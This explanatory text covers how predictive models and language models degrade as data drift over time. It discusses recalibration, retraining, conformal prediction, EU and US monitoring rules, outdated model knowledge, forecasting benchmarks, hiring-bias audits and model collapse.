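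The ratio can also be used to calculate a model's working life, the number of years it stays above a chosen share of the fresh model's accuracy. Iovine and colleagues updated satellite-image models each year, then left them unchanged and tested them for up to six years. The models stayed above 60% for 5.1 years on average. Few organisations would accept losing 40% of achievable accuracy, and a stricter threshold would shorten the working life. Calculating the ratio also requires current outcomes, so a lender can use it only in hindsight.

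### Recalibrating, retraining and waiting for a trigger

The simplest repair is recalibration, which keeps the model and corrects its probabilities. A common method, isotonic regression, fits a step function from old predictions to observed outcome rates, never mapping a higher prediction to a lower rate. If permanent workers now default at 10% and temporary workers at 35%, it replaces their old predictions of 5% and 25% with these rates. Recalibration would have fixed most of the problem with the kidney-injury models in veterans' hospitals, which still ranked patients well.

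Recalibration fails when the ranking is wrong. Suppose the two groups' default rates swap, and the lender somehow has outcomes for both. The method can't give the group with the higher old prediction a lower rate, so it pools them and predicts 17% for everyone, which is right on average but no longer distinguishes between applicants.

Retraining can correct the ranking, but the developer must decide how much past data to use. In theory, the best training window shrinks as drift speeds up. In Toronto, retraining on the last 60 days of data worked better than using the longer histories Subasri and colleagues tried.

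Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared several strategies on 1,347,681 American loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018, about 20% of which defaulted. Each strategy began with a model trained on loans from before 2010 and predicted defaults year by year to 2018. The triggered strategy checked whether the features had shifted. It recalibrated the model after a moderate shift if calibration was poor, and retrained it after a severe shift. Over nine years it retrained once and recalibrated twice. Rahman and Tabassum calculated costs by assuming that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration.

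| Strategy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Average yearly change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update on a trigger | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that the triggered strategy was the steadiest and cost 73% less than yearly retraining. The fourth column measures steadiness by adding the absolute changes in AUC and calibration error from one year to the next, so improvements count as instability, and a model that is equally bad every year would get a perfect score. The confidence intervals for this measure also overlap. The triggered strategy achieved about three-fifths of yearly retraining's gain in AUC and hardly improved calibration. Part of the gain from retraining may come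 from larger training sets, if the platform issued more loans in later years.

The comparison favours updating in two ways. The strategies update this year's model with last year's loan outcomes, although many of those loans would still be running. The trigger's thresholds are also based on drift over the same nine years, which a lender starting in 2010 could not have known. The trigger would also miss pure concept drift, because it checks the model's errors only when the features have shifted.

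None of these strategies supplies outcomes for the applicants a lender refuses, so a retrained model can repeat the old one's errors about them.

### Predicting the next model from earlier ones

Retraining always lags behind the present because it uses existing data. If models change in a regular way from year to year, a developer might instead predict next year's model. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested whether this is possible without future data.

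They first measured how quickly a language model goes out of date on news articles, using perplexity, which is high when a model predicts text badly. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. They trained one model in January 2012 and left it unchanged, and updated another every month. On later news, the unchanged model's perplexity was about 30% higher.

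They then compared ways of producing a model for future periods. Write θₜ for the parameters of the latest model and θₜ₋₁ for those of the one before it. The simplest option is to keep using θₜ. Averaging combines the parameters of all past models. Downscaling multiplies the latest parameters by a number α between 0 and 1, which makes the model less confident. Extrapolation continues the most recent change:

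θ(future) = θₜ + α(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

If the lender's model gave temporary contracts a weight of 1.8 last year and 1.6 this year, extrapolation with α = 1 would predict 1.4 next year.

Madaan and colleagues tested these methods on news text and news summaries from 2012 to 2016, using two versions of the language model T5 with 70 million and 770 million parameters. They also used four of the dated collections in the Wild-Time benchmark: yearbook portraits, news headlines, arXiv papers and satellite images. After each period, they tested every method on the next 12 months of data for the news text and summaries, and on the next three to ten years for the Wild-Time collections. They chose α using only past data.

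No method consistently beat the latest model. Averaging usually did worse, probably because older parameters reflected conditions that no longer held. Downscaling lowered perplexity on both news tasks but did poorly on the other four collections. Extrapolation did worse than the latest model, and two more elaborate versions that learned the typical change from past models did not beat it either. For news summaries, the researchers also chose α for extrapolation using future data, which no real user would have. The best α was often below 1 and sometimes negative, meaning that a step backwards would have been better than continuing the trend.

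The tests on the Wild-Time collections also included methods designed for changing data. Three were domain-generalisation methods, including invariant risk minimisation, and two were continual-learning methods, which limit how much a model forgets when it learns something new. Another baseline was trained on all the data so far. None of these was consistently best, and the latest model generally performed well compared with them.

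Averaging and extrapolation both improved when the researchers started each month's training from the previous month's model instead of from the same original pretrained one. This kept successive models close together, but their parameters also grew steadily larger. That growth may explain why downscaling helped on news.

Madaan and colleagues give two explanations for the failures. The first is the no-free-lunch argument that no method can be best for every possible future. The second is that many different sets of parameters can give a neural network exactly the same predictions. If a network has two interchangeable internal units, one with a weight of 3 and the other with −1, swapping them doesn't change its predictions. But averaging the original and swapped versions gives both units a weight of 1, which is a different network. The parameters of successive models can therefore seem to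 jump around even if the predictions change smoothly, and the direction of the last parameter change may mean little.

They tested the second explanation on artificial data whose true parameters followed a smooth curve. Extrapolation worked for a linear model, which has only one best set of parameters, but failed for a neural network. Extrapolation might therefore work for the lender's simple scorecard if its weights follow a trend, which is again an assumption about the future. The result covers only these ways of combining past models, so it doesn't rule out forecasting a change whose form is known, such as a seasonal pattern.

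### Admitting more uncertainty

When a model can't stay accurate, its forecasts can at least come with an accurate measure of their uncertainty. Conformal prediction provides this by turning a single forecast into a range. Suppose a hospital predicts each day's admissions and wants a range that contains the true number 90% of the time. It finds the error size that 90% of its past forecasts did not exceed, then adds and subtracts that amount from today's forecast. This works if past and future errors come from the same distribution.

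Earlier work relaxed this condition only partly. Some methods use importance weighting, which requires pure covariate shift and accurate weights. Others require the new distribution to stay within a known distance of the old one. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the range after every outcome. Their method changes the error target αₜ, the share of misses the hospital uses to set that day's range:

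αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the miss rate the hospital wants, errₜ is 1 if the range missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the target adjusts. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the target from 0.10 to 0.082, which widens the next range. A hit raises it from 0.10 to 0.102, which narrows the next range slightly, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these steps. After T days, the actual miss rate differs from α by exactly (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γT), with the final target taken at t = T. The target can't run away. Once it falls to zero the range becomes infinitely wide and can't miss, so the next step raises it, and once it reaches 1 the range is empty and must miss, so the next step lowers it. The gap between the actual and intended miss rates is therefore at most

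(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

In the example this is 46/T, or 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 days and under 1 point after 5,000. The argument doesn't depend on how the data are distributed, so the guarantee holds even if someone picks the outcomes to defeat the model.

This guarantee is weak, however, because it covers only the average over the whole data stream, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes. The ranges could miss every day for a week after a sudden change, or miss mostly on days when the hospital is full, and still contain the true value 90% of the time in the long run.

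The method doesn't improve the forecasts themselves. If a new clinic nearby takes away 30 patients a day and nobody updates the model, its forecasts will stay 30 too high, and the ranges will widen until they include the true number. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the widest possible answer is "either", which is accurate but doesn't help the lender decide whom to approve, though it could be a useful signal that a person should review the case. The update also needs each outcome soon after the prediction, so the lender with three-year loans would issue ranges for three years before the first correction.

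### Legal duties after deployment

The EU AI Act will require some of this monitoring. Article 72 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or support certain police decisions. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Providers must document a monitoring system and actively collect and analyse data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime", detailed enough to check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements. The duty excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces, so outsiders may learn least about systems that direct patrols.

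The Act leaves the choice of monitor and threshold to providers, at least for now. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. Spain's AI regulator has already published a guide. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, the guide recommends tracking indicators with automatic alerts and lists ageing training data as one cause of performance problems.

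Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. The rule seems to apply directly to a patrol system that updates itself daily from its own discoveries. It is less clear that it covers a model that stays fixed in use while its decisions shape the training data for the next version.

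These requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The requirements now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, employment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The monitoring duty is in a different chapter, but it will probably have little practical effect before those dates because the postponement covers the rules that define high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* adds that for some products the Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15, which include the feedback-loop rule, where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

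Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and that a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A lender could therefore stay outside the monitoring rules by leaving an old model unchanged. It is uncertain whether routine retraining on newer data counts as a significant design change, which gives a cautious lender a reason to put off updating.

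American medical device regulation addresses updates more directly. Since a 2022 change in the law, the Food and Drug Administration has been able to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. It can then make those changes without a new application. The agency's December 2024 guidance applies this to software that uses AI. Such a plan could allow a hospital model to retrain on recent patients whenever a monitor detects a shift, provided each new version passes a fixed test. The test would still need outcome data that the model's own use has not distorted.

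## Do large pretrained models escape the assumption?

A lender that retrains its scorecard needs enough recent outcomes of its own each time. Large pretrained models seem to remove that need, because developers train them once on a huge mixture of data from many sources and users then apply them to tasks the developers never prepared them for. Larger and more varied training data leave fewer new cases without a precedent, but the data still end on some date, and the model applies only patterns from before then.

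Language models, the best-known example, learn to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, from the preceding text. In the lender's terms, the preceding text supplies the features and the next word is the outcome, so anyone who uses the model assumes that similar texts will still continue in similar ways. The cutoff is the latest date the training text covers. That text determines the facts the model learns, such as who runs a company, as well as its habits of wording and the links it makes between kinds of people and outcomes, such as which names go with which jobs.

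### Old facts and old wording

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model as encoding facts as they stood at its cutoff. Some answers were already out of date by then, because the training text spans many years. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines open models that can produce the newer fact but give the older one by default, for instance when someone asks who holds an office. Changing the internal values of a single layer flipped the outdated answer in 72% to 85% of cases. The newer fact was therefore present but had less influence on the answer, much as new files can have less influence than old ones in a pooled training set.

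Wording also drifts over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examined three collections of web text that start in 2013. The proportions of topics and of parts of speech moved almost steadily away from their 2013 values. Part of the change came from how the text was collected. In 2017 Common Crawl, the archive behind all three, widened its coverage, and the number of distinct sites at least doubled.

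They then trained a separate small language model on each year's text and tested it on every other year. If L(s, t) is the loss on year t of a model trained on year s, the cost of the mismatch is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Subtracting L(t, t) removes the effect of some years being harder to predict. The remaining loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test. It was larger when the training year came first, probably because text can mention earlier events but not later ones. The news model left unchanged from 2012 had the same problem, with higher perplexity on later articles. Classifiers built on frozen pretrained text encoders can degrade much less, as most of those for arXiv papers did.

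### Accuracy by date

Dai, Teehan and Ren's *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) was the first large test of how models' accuracy on current events changes with the date of the events. It used language models to write 31,510 questions from news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024, and tested the models of the time on them without access to news. From the start of that period to the end, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on questions with four options. GPT-4's accuracy on the four-option questions fell by about 4% a year for questions dated before its April 2023 cutoff and by about 19% a year for those dated after it.

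Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, report that even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes/no questions right by exploiting shortcuts. They judged over 90% of the questions too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a named block in Detroit. The accuracy levels are therefore unreliable. This objection applies less to the downward trend, though in autumn 2024 Dai and colleagues changed the models that wrote the questions, which may have affected the last few months.

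Results for newer models vary with the subject. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine recent models on puzzles that people had posted online. All nine did worse on the newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier, by 6 to 24 percentage points, but only the three largest drops exceeded twice their standard error. Two of those three were for Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, whose training data ran to June 2026 and so covered the period of the newest puzzles. Lack of exposure cannot explain those two drops, and the newest puzzles may just be harder. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026), by contrast, a small open model answered 65% of 8,950 *Jeopardy!* clues broadcast after its cutoff, barely below its score on older ones. Most quiz clues presumably concern events from long before the broadcast.

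Medical knowledge changes faster than quiz knowledge. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 questions about points on which a newer clinical guideline contradicts an older one from the same organisation. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the superseded one 15% of the time. The more recent the newer guideline, the lower the accuracy, in a roughly linear decline with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because recent guidelines appear less often in the training text than established ones. The models did much worse when asked what an older guideline had recommended, which matters to a doctor or researcher reviewing past treatment.

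Either thin coverage of recent material or real change in the world would produce such a slope. *LibEvoBench* (2026) helps separate the two by testing how well models write code that calls software libraries. Scores were flat across release dates when a library's interface had stayed the same. When it had changed, scores fell by 4.8 points across releases before the models' cutoffs and by a further 8.3 points after them. The paper attributes the decline to how much code using each version existed by the time of training. A model can therefore be out of date on a version released before its cutoff but still be right about an old interface that hasn't changed.

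Mathematics is the extreme case of an interface that nobody changes. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight models on research questions in mathematics and physics spanning 26 months and found no drop after the cutoff, although the phrasing of the questions might also explain that. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Learned regularities could probably yield a new result in mathematics because an inference that was valid in the training text is valid in every later proof, whereas the link between a job contract and default can change.

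### What search restores

Most chatbots can now search the web for facts from after their training cutoff. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 five-option questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six languages. In a comparison, accuracy was 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it. The scores would be lower in ordinary use, since accuracy fell by 16% to 17% on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

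Search replaces the assumption that old facts still hold with the assumption that the right current page is easy to find. Over 70% of the errors came from retrieval, and when a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always extracted the correct answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79% compared with 89% to 91% elsewhere, and chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The gain was smaller in medicine, where search tools changed accuracy by between −3% and +14% in the tests by Guan and colleagues.

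An old model may do worse on newer material even when it is given up-to-date text. Dai and colleagues gave models the article that contained each answer. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but most models were still less accurate on newer articles, which the researchers attribute to outdated internal representations.

### Forecasting events that have not happened

A model with search still cannot look up an outcome that has not happened yet. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search and no other context. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. On later questions, four Claude models from the second half of 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes for every question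 would have scored 0.216, so the models did only slightly better than a constant forecast.

Systems that search for news, split a question into parts and combine several models do far better. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* to comparing improving machines with a fixed human score. But in September AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, where they competed against people forecasting at the same time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of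 the best human forecasters*.

These systems still depend on what others know now. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price for some questions. Dominus calculated in *The Copier Line* (2026) that, as of 11 August 2026, 442 of its 527 forecasters had scored worse than that price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested.

Good scores on ordinary questions may also not carry over to questions about what a new policy would do. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, around November 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These questions raise the problem Lucas identified in economics, because the condition may change the relationships in past data.

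### Testing on a past the model has read

Waiting for events to happen takes months, so researchers often test forecasters on past events, whose outcomes may already be in the training text. This is a worse version of the problem with random splits.

Instructions do not remove what a model has learned. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. This closed 48% of the gap between their errors on questions resolved before and after their cutoffs. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. To check that the later questions were not simply harder, the researchers compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1, whose training stopped earlier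 (0.204). The two were about equal on questions that were new to both.

Restricting a search engine to old pages does not solve the problem either. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked date-limited searches for about 390 resolved questions. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, often because an old page had later updates or a sidebar linking to newer stories. A model scored 0.108 with pages that revealed a lot and 0.242 with clean pages, where lower is better. The score with clean pages was no better than without any search.

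A little leakage is enough to distort a test. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as a pull towards the truth:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the share of the outcome that the model has absorbed. Leakage multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)². Suppose a model without leakage would give 60% to an event that then happens, a squared error of 0.16. With w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 80% and the squared error falls to 0.04, so absorbing half of the outcome removes three-quarters of the error.

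Researchers usually check for memorisation by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, but this can mislead. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions resolved after their cutoffs, which the models could not have memorised. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half, because a model has more relevant background on the months just after its training ends. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate this advantage from memorisation, however many questions a researcher adds. They suggest looking for a jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since background knowledge fades gradually while memorised outcomes stop there. They also suggest comparing the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff.

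Some developers avoid the problem by training only on text from before a fixed date, so the training data cannot include later events. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) does this with Polish text from before 1918 and describes an earlier series of twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. But such models are too old and usually too small to show how a current model would forecast.

### Forecasters pretrained on many series

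Time-series foundation models apply the same idea to numbers. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that developers pretrain these models on a large and varied collection of series, such as sales, temperatures and electricity use. A user then gives the model the recent history of a new series and gets a forecast without adjusting any parameters.

With a pretrained forecaster, the hospital's admissions no longer have to follow one fixed distribution, but the patterns in them, and what tends to follow each pattern, must still match the training collection. When the new clinic drew patients away, the hospital's own model kept forecasting too many admissions until somebody updated it. A pretrained forecaster also has no sign of the change on the day the clinic opens, but it takes the last few weeks as input, so its forecast can fall within days if series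 in its training collection usually stayed low after a similar drop. If most of those drops were holidays, the forecast may climb back too soon.

Evidence on how these models handle structural breaks is still limited. Jetwiriyanon (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested three pretrained forecasters, Chronos, TimeGPT and Moirai, on economic series with such breaks. Overall, they matched or beat the leading specialised models. Their accuracy fell during rapid shocks but recovered faster than that of classical models, as one would expect if pretrained models adapt through their input. However, tests on past shocks may overstate their accuracy, because a model trained on other countries' figures for 2020 has in effect already seen the pandemic.

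Whether pretrained forecasters beat simple baselines depends on how much history the user has. *t0* (2026), written by the developers of one such model, reports that the best pretrained forecasters now beat baselines tuned for each task on public benchmarks. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compared pretrained forecasters with four classical methods on 30 data sets. On small data sets with a seasonal pattern, pretrained forecasters were the only good choice when less than a fifth of the history was available. As the history grew, classical methods overtook them on half of these data sets.

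Simple methods also achieve much of the gain in predicting how accurate language models will be. Thomas and colleagues tracked 19 open models on 12 dated benchmarks. Using last year's score as the forecast gave an average error about a third lower than using the average of all past years. On monthly data, every method that modelled the series did better still, including the pretrained Chronos-2 and simple exponential smoothing, which gives older scores steadily less weight.

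### Names on a CV

An employer that screens CVs with a language model relies on correlations from other people's text, even if it has never trained a model on its own records. The common test for bias changes only the name on a CV. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) follows an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers identical CVs under different names to measure the effect of race.

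*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models this way, each on more than 24,000 paired job postings. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured White candidates by 2.12 percentage points. The gap was 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024 and had disappeared by 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gender gap.

The history recorded in the training text cannot have reversed within a year, so the most likely cause is the further training that developers use to shape a model's answers. Old correlations in the text therefore do not necessarily affect the model's decisions. An employer's screening tool can also change direction when the vendor replaces the model, even if the applicants and jobs stay the same.

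A gap of zero on names is narrower evidence than it appears. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) finds that an audit's design can shift the result about as much as the applicants' demographics do. It also cites research in which explicitly unbiased models still formed biased associations, and in which models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. A test that changes only the names cannot detect a penalty for other words, such as the one Amazon's tool gave to "women's". Treating names equally also doesn't make a model seek out unfamiliar candidates, as the uncertainty bonus did in the hiring experiment.

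### When models train on model output

Language models also change the text that later models learn from. Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on the two web collections that extend past 2022. Its estimates were flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and rose sharply after that, as did the frequency of telltale words such as "delve".

Training each generation of models on the output of the last can cause model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts Shumailov and colleagues' finding that rare events in the original data disappear and the models' behaviour narrows. Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model learns that probability exactly. If it writes 1,000 new texts, the chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. A successor trained only on those texts has no record of the disease, and neither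 will any model after it. If the disease does appear in the first round, there is a similar risk of losing it in the next. Real models add their own errors to this sampling noise.

When synthetic data replace real data completely, collapse is inevitable, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version for data from a normal distribution. After T generations, the expected total variation distance from the original distribution is at least

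1 − exp(−T²d / (128πn))

where d is the effective number of dimensions and n the sample size. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, this is 0.22 after 100 generations and 0.63 after 200. The guaranteed damage grows slowly at first and then accelerates.

If the original 1,000 texts stay in the training set as new ones are added, the text about the rare disease stays too. *The Deterministic Horizon* finds that retaining even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference, and *SynthSentry* (2026) lists accumulating real data among the remedies that work. But *Context Collapse* also cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

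Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes the original worry as performance that degrades with each cycle until the model is useless. Its own definition requires only that a model perform significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model that stops improving at a good level has collapsed only in the second sense. Web archives keep their old pages, so language models are closer to the accumulating case. The risk is probably greatest for recent and rare subjects, on which little human text exists from before 2022.

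Checking synthetic data before training on them is another safeguard. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a design in which a model writes new questions, a strong verified labeller answers them, and developers fine-tune the same base model on all the verified data so far. This works best where somebody can check an answer at once, as with a program or a proof. A lender that generated artificial borrowers would have to wait for real loans to run their course before it could check the artificial borrowers' default rates.
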